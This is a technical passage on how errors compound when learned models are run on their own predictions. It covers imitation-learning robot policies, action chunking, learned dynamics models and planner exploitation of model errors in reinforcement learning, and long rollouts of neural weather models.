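The opposite case is a room whose temperature moves halfway back to 20°C every minute. The recordings stay within a tenth of a degree of 20°C, and in that range the model's predictions are 0.1°C too warm. If the error stayed at 0.1°C, a rollout from 20°C would settle at 20.2°C. Above 20.1°C, however, the model has no data, and its slope is 0.9 instead of the true 0.5. The rollout therefore settles at 20.6°C, where the one-step error is 0.3°C, three times the value in the offline test. Neither the room nor the model enlarges a difference between two temperatures, since every slope is below 1. The rollout ends up 0.6°C too warm instead of 0.2°C because the model's one-step error grew outside the recorded range.

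When both causes are present, each makes the other worse. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 while the rollout is within 0.5 of the true state (the familiar region) and 0.1 beyond that, always in the same direction. With a gain of 1, the total error after 40 steps is 0.4, so the rollout never leaves the familiar region. With a gain of 1.1, the total would be 4.4 if each step added only 0.01 everywhere. With the larger errors outside the familiar region, the rollout leaves that region at step 19 and the total reaches 10.2. In this example, the model's poor accuracy outside the familiar region has no effect until amplification carries the rollout there. The gain may also be higher outside the training data, where training did nothing to control the model's slope.

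To find which cause dominates in a failing loop, an engineer can measure the one-step error on states from the rollout. An error much larger than the offline error points to distribution shift, while an error of similar size points to amplification. To measure this error, the engineer needs the correct output for states that the component itself produced. For a driving policy, an expert can say how to steer from the edge of the road. For a model of a simulated system, the engineer can restart the simulator from the predicted state. Nobody can restart the real atmosphere from a forecast, so weather forecasters would have to use a conventional weather model instead, which has its own errors.

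## Robot policies learned from demonstrations

A robot's policy chooses an action based on the current state, and the physical response to that action produces the next state. Behaviour cloning trains the policy only on states and actions recorded from an expert.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for long tasks treats a learner as agreeing with the expert only when their actions match exactly, but a robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as positions or forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much this matters. If the expert's action is a function of a single number, with slope at most 1, a learner with n examples can come within about 1/n of the right action and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. With a thousand examples, its errors would be about a thousandth, but it would still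 disagree with the expert at nearly every step. The outcome then depends on whether the feedback loop amplifies or shrinks these small errors.

### When the system and the expert are both stable

A system has *incremental stability* if the differences between any two of its runs die out exponentially. The two runs may start from different states and receive different actions. After t steps, the distance between them must be at most

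C·ρ^t·(distance at the start) + C·(ρ^(t−1)·d(1) + ρ^(t−2)·d(2) + … + d(t))

Here d(k) is the difference between the two actions at step k, ρ is below 1, and C is at least 1. Values of C above 1 allow transient growth. With C = 1, the effect of small action errors levels off as it does in a contraction with gain ρ.

In many robot arms, the effect of a small disturbance fades without any help from the policy. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that policies often command only the position of the robot's hand. A fast conventional controller then drives the joints towards that position, which counteracts the disturbance. The loop is usually stable under the expert's control too, because the expert corrects deviations. But a copy of the expert makes action errors that depend on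 the state, so a deviation can lead to a wrong action that enlarges it.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that policies that imitate an expert can fail badly even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert. Their result covers smooth policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and policies that add the same kind of random noise in every state. A policy's execution error is how much worse it performs than the expert when it runs on its own. On some problems, every such policy has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. This lower bound stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how steep and how curved the policy may be.

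The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the policy adds an action v to p and an action u to q. With the settings from their experiment, rounded, the systems and their experts are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next q | 1.125q + 0.19p + u | −0.97q + 0.19p + u |
| Next p | −0.19q + 0.75p + v | 0.75p + v |
| Expert's u | −1.125q − 0.19p | 0.97q − 0.19p |
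| Expert's v | 0.19q | 0 |

If the policy does nothing, p and q both eventually shrink to zero in either system. Each expert brings q to zero in one step. The demonstrations near zero contain only states with q = 0, where the two experts choose the same actions and the two systems respond identically. The demonstrations therefore show how the expert responds to p but not to q.

A smooth copy that matches these recordings chooses u close to aq − 0.19p, where the demonstrations do not determine a. Its response to p cancels the systems' 0.19p term, so each step multiplies q by 1.125 + a in system A and by a − 0.97 in system B. q shrinks only when its factor is between −1 and 1. The two factors always differ by about 2.09, so they cannot both be in that range, and q grows in at least one system. If the learner copies expert A but the robot is in system B, q more than doubles in size at every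 step. The best compromise for a enlarges q by a factor of about 1.047 per step in both systems, or almost a hundredfold in 100 steps.

In system A, the cancellation causes the harm. Without a policy, a positive q pushes p down, and a negative p then pulls q back. The expert replaces this natural correction with a better one. The copy learns to remove the natural correction but can't learn the replacement from the recordings.

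A learner could copy these straight-line rules exactly, so the proof also needs a source of small errors. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a curved function that no finite set of examples can fully determine. A small error there leaves q slightly off zero. No demonstration contains this state, and the copy's untrained response to it pushes the gain above 1.

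Changing the training method doesn't help if the policy is still of this simple kind. The bound also applies to methods that learn from recorded rewards, as long as the learner never interacts with the system. A learner that knew the system's equations could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a four-number version of system A, in runs of up to 32 steps. They trained the policies on 8,192 demonstrations and measured how far q strayed from zero. Plain cloning with a squared-error loss did worst, and its deviation grew during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A *diffusion policy*, which produces each action by gradually refining random noise, did better. Executing actions in chunks of four or eight without feedback improved the results further. Random actions and no action at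 all caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate and eventually became smaller than those of every learned policy. The measure favours doing nothing, since it doesn't include whether p moves as it would under the expert. Still, the result shows that the instability came from the copied policy, not the system.

### Policies and data that avoid the bound

A one-number system shows how more complex policies can escape. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then adds the policy's action, and the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth policy responds to a small x with roughly kx, so the gain is the size of k + 1.1 or of k − 1.1, and one of these is at least 1.1. Unlike systems A and B, this system is unstable by itself, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that the following strategies also work on the problem in their proof:

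- *Using time or memory.* The policy alternates between −1.1x and 1.1x. One of these cancels x exactly, so the error is gone within two steps. A policy with memory could instead work out the sign from the last few states.
- *Using randomness that depends on the state.* The policy picks −1.1x or 1.1x with equal probability. Each step either removes the error or multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, only about one run in a thousand still has an error, although that error is about 2,700 times its original size.
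- *Using sudden changes.* The policy divides the possible sizes of x into bands and switches between −1.1x and 1.1x from one band to the next. A wrong choice enlarges x until it enters a band where the choice is right. The error never exceeds about five times its original size.

A non-Markovian policy's action depends on more than the current state, as in the alternating strategy. Action chunks are non-Markovian too, because most actions in a chunk depend on an earlier state. The randomness in a diffusion policy can vary with the state. For a broad class of policies with such randomness, Simchowitz and colleagues still proved a weaker lower bound, in which the large errors are rare.

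Better data can help a simple policy. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction around its usual path, the execution error of plain cloning grows at most linearly with the length of the run. Recordings with this spread contain small deviations in q as well as in p, so they show how the expert responds to both. This result requires the expert to stabilise the system, which need not be stable by itself.

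Without such data, every method can fail on an unstable system. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which the system is unstable on its own but the expert keeps it stable. The error of any policy learned only from the demonstrations, however complex, can then double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, an error of 0.000001 would grow to about 1 after 20 steps. The construction requires a state described by many numbers, and slightly more of them for longer runs.

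### Executing actions in chunks

Zhang and colleagues proved a general guarantee for action chunking in systems that are stable by themselves. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot executes them all before the policy receives a new observation. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the length of the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the policy's steepness and the system's stability constants.

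A policy cannot react wrongly to a deviation while it receives no feedback. Suppose a deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step if the policy does nothing, but a badly copied policy pushes outwards by 0.2 times the deviation. With feedback at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 each time, so after 24 steps it has grown almost tenfold.

Now suppose the policy plans a chunk of several actions at once and wrongly assumes that the deviation will shrink by 30% at each step. Its planned pushes get weaker over the chunk, while the real system keeps shrinking the deviation. After 24 steps, the deviation is about 1.5 times its original size with chunks of four actions, and about half its original size with chunks of eight. The theorem likewise requires the policy to stabilise the system it assumes when it plans, but that system need not resemble the real one.

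Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments and trained networks only to predict several actions. They used a difficult tool-hanging task from robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their expert always chose the same action in the same state, and both it and the learner received the full state, so hidden information could not explain any benefit. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. The success rate fell again when the robot went too long without feedback.

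Chunking can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found it disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no low-level controller to stabilise it.

### Is compounding error the main reason that chunks help?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mostly make up for a policy's lack of memory. People who demonstrate a task may pause, follow a plan or repeat a movement a certain number of times. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has paused. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may pause forever, while a chunk can extend past the pause into the next movement.

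The researchers tested this on a simulated task in which a robot inserts a table leg and screws it in. When the demonstrations came from a scripted expert that used only the current and previous states, policies that replanned at every step did best. They then gave the expert hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements, and an intermediate chunk length worked best, as it did with human demonstrations. In typical failures with short chunks, the robot kept aligning the leg but never inserted it.

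Compounding error mattered most when data were scarce. With demonstrations from the simple expert, executing four actions at a time worked best when there were 100 demonstrations, and executing one at a time worked best when there were 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may explain their disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who used at most 100 demonstrations. They also note that the expert in the earlier study succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs may have made the recorded actions depend on more than the current state.

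Zeng and colleagues also added expert corrections from points where the policy was failing, in three rounds of 40. For the expert with hidden plans, the corrections did not change the best chunk length, but a longer memory shortened it. With 1,000 demonstrations from that expert, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of trials. The best two-frame policy executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a tight bag, increasing the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two.

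Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separated the effect of using old observations from the effect of committing to a sequence of actions. Their delayed policies choose a new action at every step, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, these policies matched or beat chunking. An observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did.

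In some other settings, a fixed delay was not enough, but choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in all the simulated and real settings that Lazzati and colleagues tried. They explain this by comparing a chunked policy to an *ensemble*, a group of models whose errors partly differ, because the chunked policy learns to predict actions from observations of many different ages. They also found that using older observations reduces compounding error. These results are evidence against the need to commit to a whole sequence of actions, but they are compatible with the idea that fast feedback through an imperfect policy can be harmful.

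### When the object moves before the chunk ends

A chunk becomes outdated if the scene changes while the robot executes it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* using π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In one task, a real robot had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. At the fastest belt speed, 5 centimetres per second, the cube travels 2.5 centimetres while the robot executes ten actions at 20 per second. Raising the rate to 30 actions per second cuts this to 1.7 centimetres. With the best method, the higher rate increased success at that belt speed from 13% to 93%, though each figure comes from only 15 trials.

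Planning more often did not always help. One version of the policy worked best with five actions per chunk, while a version from later in training needed 15. The later version hardly moved at the start of each chunk, so if it planned again too soon, it kept repeating the slow start. The robot succeeded in 20% of trials when it executed ten actions and then stood still to compute the next chunk, compared with 60–75% for methods that computed the next chunk while the robot was moving. Methods that joined successive chunks smoothly did best, and faster computation alone was not enough.

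Other researchers let the chunk length vary. On a real robot, the method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) used long chunks while the arm moved freely and short ones when it grasped or placed a cube. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, shorten the chunk when the model's uncertainty about its actions is high, and report large improvements. Li and colleagues tried this method on the conveyor belt, where it never beat the best fixed length. The model's uncertainty can be low even when the cube is about to move away, and measuring it takes extra time.

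Training the policy to choose the chunk length may work better. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this raised a vision-language-action model's average success rate from 59.4% to 71.0% on one type of robot and from 44.5% to 71.9% on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*DREAM-Chunk*, 2026) instead generate several possible chunks and predict what would happen under each. As the robot moves, it takes its next action from the chunk whose prediction best matches what has happened so far. This made policies more robust to random disturbances, especially when the demonstrations included corrections.

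### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For a system that is unstable by itself, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead of the policy. While the expert demonstrates the task, they add random noise to each action before the robot executes it. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert's next actions show how to recover. They record the action the expert intended, without the noise, and train the policy on a mixture of these runs and ordinary ones.

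If the expert keeps the system stable, and the system and the policies are smooth enough, the squared error of a run is at most a constant times the number of steps times the squared error on this mixture. The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with the number of steps, when it could have grown exponentially. The noise does not have to explore every possible state, because the noise and the policy's mistakes both affect the robot through its actions and so push it in the same directions. The directions that the system amplifies most also appear most prominently in the data.

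Noise-free runs matter because noise can keep the expert away from its usual path. Suppose the expert always returns the robot to a target point in one step, but noise then pushes it away again. If the state consists of many numbers, random noise almost never leaves the robot very close to the target. A policy could match all the noisy recordings and still choose the wrong action at the target, a mistake that a single noise-free run would reveal.

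Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two that collect data in several rounds. DAgger asks the expert to label states that the policy has reached, and DART adjusts the noise to match the policy's errors. All three used the same total number of demonstrations, which DAgger and DART split into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, simple noise did about as well as the other two. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable, because DAgger's poor early policies can reach states that are unhelpful to label and DART's noise can become too strong.

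On HalfCheetah, policies trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly. Once the data included enough noisy runs, the exact share of runs without added noise mattered little. Random pushes may be impractical for delicate real tasks, and the theory does not fully cover systems whose behaviour changes abruptly.

### Noise from training itself

Small random changes in a network's weights during training can have a similar effect to errors in the data. The weights fluctuate because each update uses a small random batch of examples, and they keep fluctuating even when the average error has almost stopped falling. Block and colleagues traced the large swings in their simulated walker's reward to these fluctuations and call the effect *gradient variance amplification*.

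Two policies with almost the same average action error can perform very differently if they are near the edge of a stable region. Suppose a walker keeps its balance if one of its policy's weights is within 0.01 of the ideal value, and falls otherwise. Increasing that weight's error from 0.009 to 0.011 hardly affects the average action error, but it makes the walker fall. An offline test therefore can't reliably pick the better of two such policies.

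Block and colleagues made the imitation problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 long demonstrations, a deterministic expert and a network that could represent the expert exactly. The swings continued even when they supplied new data at every training step, so a shortage of demonstrations was not the cause. Larger networks, transformers and standard methods against overfitting did not remove the swings either. Using batches 16 times larger and reducing the size of the weight updates early in training both helped, but they slowed training considerably.

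The most effective remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. The researchers kept a second copy of the network and, after each update, moved its weights a small fraction of the way towards the current ones. Averaging smooths out random fluctuations, so the copy is less likely to cross into an unstable region. This reduced the swings across network types and tasks and did not lower performance in any of their experiments. The benefit was smaller where the swings were smaller to begin with, as on a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot.

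Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same sensitivity. Models one training update apart sometimes continued the same opening with different plots, even when each always chose its most likely next word. Averaging the weights also made these models' training more stable and lowered their prediction error.

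## Learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

A learned dynamics model predicts a system's next state from the current state and an action. It predicts several steps ahead in a pure rollout, using each predicted state as the input to the next step, without the new camera images that a robot's policy receives.

Learned dynamics models are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, such as a point for every metre a robot walks. Real trials are slow and can damage the robot, so the agent tries actions in the model first. To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the state after each one and adds up the predicted rewards. It repeats this for hundreds of sequences and executes the best one, or executes only the start of it and then plans again from the new real state. An agent can also train a policy on predicted steps as if they were real.

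### How errors grow before any planning

Lambert and colleagues measured how quickly prediction errors grow in a system whose stability they could set exactly. At each step, the system multiplied its state, a vector of three numbers, by a matrix, then added the effect of a random action and noise of up to 0.01. The matrix had the same number ρ all along its diagonal, random numbers above the diagonal and zeros below it, so all its eigenvalues equalled ρ. For each value of ρ, the researchers trained networks on 100 recorded runs and tested them on 100 others.

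When the system was clearly stable, the error soon levelled off, and values of ρ below 0.25 all gave similar results. As ρ approached 1, the error rose steeply. Above 1, it grew too fast to compute or plot in practice.

An error that levels off can still be too large for the predictions to be useful. In this system, a model that predicted zero for every state did about as well as the neural networks. One reason is that the effect of the actions changed at random from run to run, so no model could learn it. Removing that effect reduced the error about a hundredfold. The researchers note that errors usually level off only after the predictions have become useless for control.

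Noise and state size mattered less. More noise made the predictions worse but did not make errors grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 numbers to 81 did not make them grow faster either, as long as the researchers limited the size of the matrix entries. Without that limit, the larger system amplified errors more, because each number in the next state was a sum of more terms.

The team also tested models of three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a hovering quadrotor and an arm reaching for a target. The errors differed greatly between robots, and no type of model was the most accurate on all three. With data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models that predicted in longer time steps were more accurate, much as Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network was.

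These tests gave the model a fixed list of actions, which can make errors grow faster than a policy that reacts to the predicted states would. Suppose a system multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, and a policy subtracts half the current state, so that each step multiplies the state by 0.6 instead. With a fixed list of actions, an error grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times larger after 50 steps. If the policy chooses each action from the predicted state, the error shrinks by 40% per step. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found the same difference in experiments. When the policy could react, long rollouts did not always make errors grow exponentially, and they could give better estimates of future reward than methods without a model.

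### Why planning makes errors worse

A planner searches for the plan, or sequence of actions, with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its predicted reward is too high. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their total rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top-ranked plan's predicted reward will typically be about 3.2 points too high, compared with about 1.5 if there are only ten plans. A test on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this overestimate, because their average error is zero.

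A planner can exploit errors in a learned model by choosing actions that the model wrongly predicts will work well, which researchers call *model exploitation*. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In its example, a planner controlled three valves in a simulated chemical reactor. The planner changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor did not behave as the model predicted, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found actions that made a humanoid float in midair.

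*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how a plan changes during the search. The paper studied *latent world models*, which compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. In one task, called Wall, an agent must go through a door into another room. The planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times.

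The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The team traced this to a fault in the training data. For the same action, the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal because those recordings contained the same fault. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

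Longer searches were not always this harmful. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped only partly on Wall, because a planner can also combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicts badly. A consistency check that penalised plans whose actions did not match the predicted states worked better. It used a small network trained to estimate the total of the actions between two successive states. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to the planning time. On the six combinations where the planner already worked well, it did not significantly raise success and sometimes lowered it.

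*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them exactly in their true order, apart from trivial cases where every policy scores the same. However, a planner may never find the wrongly ranked pair, and the loss may be small. The paper also gives a weaker definition that tolerates small mistakes and derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid larger ones.

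### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limited both error growth and the policy's exploitation of model errors by keeping rollouts short. Its method, *model-based policy optimisation* (MBPO), stores every state the agent has actually visited. It picks one of these at random, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and adds the predicted steps to the policy's training data. These *branched rollouts* can start late in a long task, so the agent can practise the 800th step without the model first having to predict the 799 before it.

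The best value of k depends on two errors. The stored states come from older policies, so they differ from those the current policy would reach. A longer rollout reduces this difference but adds more model error. The bound that Janner and colleagues proved simplifies to

true return ≥ predicted return − 2r·[γ^k·p/(1 − γ)² + k·m/(1 − γ)]

The return is the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The largest possible reward per step is r. The quantity p measures how much the policy has changed since the agent collected the data, and m measures the model's one-step error on the states the current policy visits. Both are distances between probability distributions and range from 0 to 1.

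Extending the rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term in the brackets by γ^k·p/(1 − γ) and raises the second by m/(1 − γ), so it improves the bound as long as m is less than γ^k·p. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 11 steps if the model error is 90% of the policy change, and 69 steps if it is half. If the model error is at least as large as the policy change, the bound is best with no rollout.

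An earlier version of the bound used only the model's error on the old policy's states. To allow for the change of policy, it replaced m with m + 2p. Because m + 2p is always greater than γ^k·p, the bound never justified using the model. Janner and colleagues then measured how model error grows as the policy changes and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data, which supported the version above.

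The bound explains the trade-off but is hard to use for choosing k. In a simulator without randomness, even a tiny difference between the predicted and true states counts as a complete error in m, so almost every prediction of a continuous position is wrong by this standard.

The researchers therefore chose the rollout length, k, by experiment. They kept k at 1 throughout training for three of the simulated robots. They increased it from 1 to 15 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 1 to 25 for the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. On Hopper, one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained worse policies than shorter ones did. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, the same learning method without a model, did after 3 million.

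The policies did not visibly exploit errors in the models. The rewards that the Hopper model predicted for a trained policy closely followed the real ones, and the models tended to underestimate rewards across the tasks.

MBPO can still fail when compounding error is impossible. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), it did not improve the policy at all on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that runs on the same physics software as Hopper and Ant. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for the cause using one-step rollouts, where error cannot compound. In a humanoid task, the network's state and reward targets had very different scales, so training neglected the rewards and the model predicted almost no reward. The model also predicted changes in the state, which made its outputs very uncertain on this task.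 After the researchers rescaled the targets and had the model predict the next state directly, MBPO outperformed soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks where it had failed.

### Using several models to detect unfamiliar states

An ensemble of networks can indicate where a learned model is unreliable. The networks start from different random weights or train on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree on states like those in the data and to differ elsewhere, where the data do not determine the answer. An agent can use this disagreement to penalise a plan or end a rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO so that rollouts run longer where the model's uncertainty is lower.

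MBPO trains seven networks and picks one at random for each predicted step. This stops the policy from relying on the mistakes of a single network, but it adds randomness that the real system does not have. Suppose an object is standing still, and the networks' predictions of its movement per step average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the predicted positions have a standard deviation of about 1, although the average prediction is right.

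*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that removes this extra randomness by separating the noise of the real system from the disagreement between networks. Infoprop also keeps a running total of the information lost to model error and ends the rollout when the total gets too high. The paper reports much longer rollouts and better data than with the usual method. However, Infoprop assumes that the networks' errors average out to roughly zero.

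Disagreement among networks doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five networks on Wall, success rose to 61%, compared with 76% for their consistency check. The networks had probably all learned from the same faulty positions, so they could agree on a wrong prediction. Two versions of MBPO with uncertainty checks likewise failed in the same way as the original until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the model's targets.

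Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, and measuring their disagreement requires a prediction from each. Penalising disagreement also discourages actions that are unfamiliar but good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays that machine, even if the second pays out more often.

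### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to avoid feeding a model's predictions back into it. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate function for each number of steps ahead. The first predicts the state after one action, the second after two, and so on up to H. To predict the eighth state, the agent gives the eighth function the real starting state and all eight actions. The policy still uses the predicted states to choose the next action.

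In the ordinary method, an error at an early step affects every later state, and therefore every later reward. The error bound for eight steps therefore includes the first step's error seven times, the second's six times, and so on, for a total of 28 error terms. The bound for the multi-step model includes each of its seven errors once. Its advantage is smaller than the ratio of 28 to 7, because predicting eight steps ahead is harder than predicting one, so the individual errors can be larger.

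The main drawback is having to train H functions instead of one. In the experiments of Asadi and colleagues, this less than doubled the total running time, because rollouts took no longer than with a one-step model. The model also cannot predict more than H steps ahead, and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length, so that four actions allow 65,536 sequences of eight. Predicting up to eight steps ahead, the method matched or outperformed one-step models on three small tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft.

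Hierarchical models also reduce the number of repeated predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes Director, in which a high-level part sets intermediate goals and a low-level part chooses the movements to reach them. Director solved three-dimensional mazes that single-level models could not.

### Are short rollouts still needed?

Limiting rollout length was still the most widely used remedy in mid-2026, according to *World Models*. Some recent methods work well with rollouts of several hundred steps, and one of them fails when its rollouts are short.

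NEUBAY, by Ni and colleagues, learns from a fixed set of recordings. After the last predicted step of a rollout, the agent adds a learned estimate of all the reward still to come. This estimate is often much too high for actions that are not in the recordings, and the agent has no further real trials to correct it. Longer rollouts reduce the estimate's influence. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its weight is 0.99 after one step but only 0.13 after 200. The agent then depends more on the model's predicted rewards, which are less biased if the model is good.

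NEUBAY ends a rollout when the disagreement in its ensemble exceeds the highest value found on the recordings. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some at least 512. Lowering the threshold so that rollouts ended sooner cut the average score on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running from 80.1 to 22.5 and made the estimates of future reward far too high.

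Long rollouts also required a more stable model. NEUBAY uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values at every step and so limits how far a single prediction can move the state. Without it, the predicted states of a running robot began to grow out of control after about ten steps. Layer normalisation prevents this growth but does not make the predictions accurate. NEUBAY also uses 100 networks. The average score fell to 71.6 with 20 networks and to 65.9 with five.

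These results do not show that long rollouts are better in general. The best method that penalises unfamiliar actions scored 83.6 on the same 12 datasets, slightly above NEUBAY. On mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best other method with a learned model scored 64.9. Long rollouts matter for NEUBAY because it has no such penalty to hold down its estimates of future reward.

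Latent world models vary widely in how long their rollouts stay accurate. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared one model's error with that of a forecast in which nothing moves. The model's error was 9% as large after 25 environment steps and 19% as large after 75. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, although its goals were 100 steps away, so rollout error was not what limited it. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts trained better robot policies over the range tested, but one of the comparison models produced badly corrupted predictions by step 100.

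Accuracy over a few steps does not indicate which models will stay accurate over many. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models and found that MoSim's error was fairly low at first but then grew exponentially, while the other three models' errors grew much less. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that developers should therefore aim for errors that stay bounded over the whole period a planner needs, as well as a low one-step error.

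A planner that searches for a long time can exploit the model even when rollouts are short. The plans that failed on Wall covered 25 actions, and the model predicted five actions at a time, so each rollout took only five predictions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* measured its low errors on recorded actions, which no planner had chosen for their predicted results.

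## Weather models run for months on their own forecasts

A neural weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere as input and predicts the state six hours later. The state is a set of maps, one for each quantity at each height, such as the temperature near the ground or the wind five kilometres up. At the usual resolution of a quarter of a degree, each map has about a million values. A two-year rollout repeats this step 2,920 times without any new observations. Many models also receive the date and fixed maps of land, sea and mountains, which stay correct even when the predicted weather is wrong.

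Developers train most of these models to forecast up to about two weeks ahead. The training data come from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model.

### Eight models over two years

Lehmann and colleagues started eight models from the weather of 1 January 2024, except FuXi, which they started a year earlier because its input data ended sooner. They checked up to nine quantities in each two-year rollout for three kinds of failure:

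- *Blow-up.* The highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe grows almost exponentially, usually over a 30-day window, and leaves the historical range.
- *Loss of seasons.* For at least 15 days, the map differs from the long-term average for the date by more than real weather from a month earlier or later would.
- *Excess fine-scale energy.* For more than 30 days, features smaller than 400 kilometres are stronger than at any time in ERA5 between 1990 and 2019.

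The table shows how many days passed before each kind of failure appeared in six of the models' air temperature two metres above the ground. "None" means the failure did not appear within the two years.

| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Excess fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
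| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

FuXi could blow up on day 5 and still keep its seasons until day 109 because a blow-up can begin at a single point, while the seasons depend on the whole map. Neither a model's size nor its general design predicted how it would fare. FuXi is the largest of the eight models, with 4.7 billion parameters. The smallest, DLESyM, has 3.5 million and never blew up or lost its seasons. Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all use similar transformers but had different results.

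Results also varied between quantities within a single rollout. FuXi's temperature about 16 kilometres up started to blow up after two days, while its sea-level pressure never did. Even in Aurora, humidity at that height stopped following the seasons after 161 days. In repeat tests from ten start dates, Aurora, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM never blew up, but SFNO sometimes did, mostly in the temperature at 16 kilometres.

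### Amplifying noise or removing it

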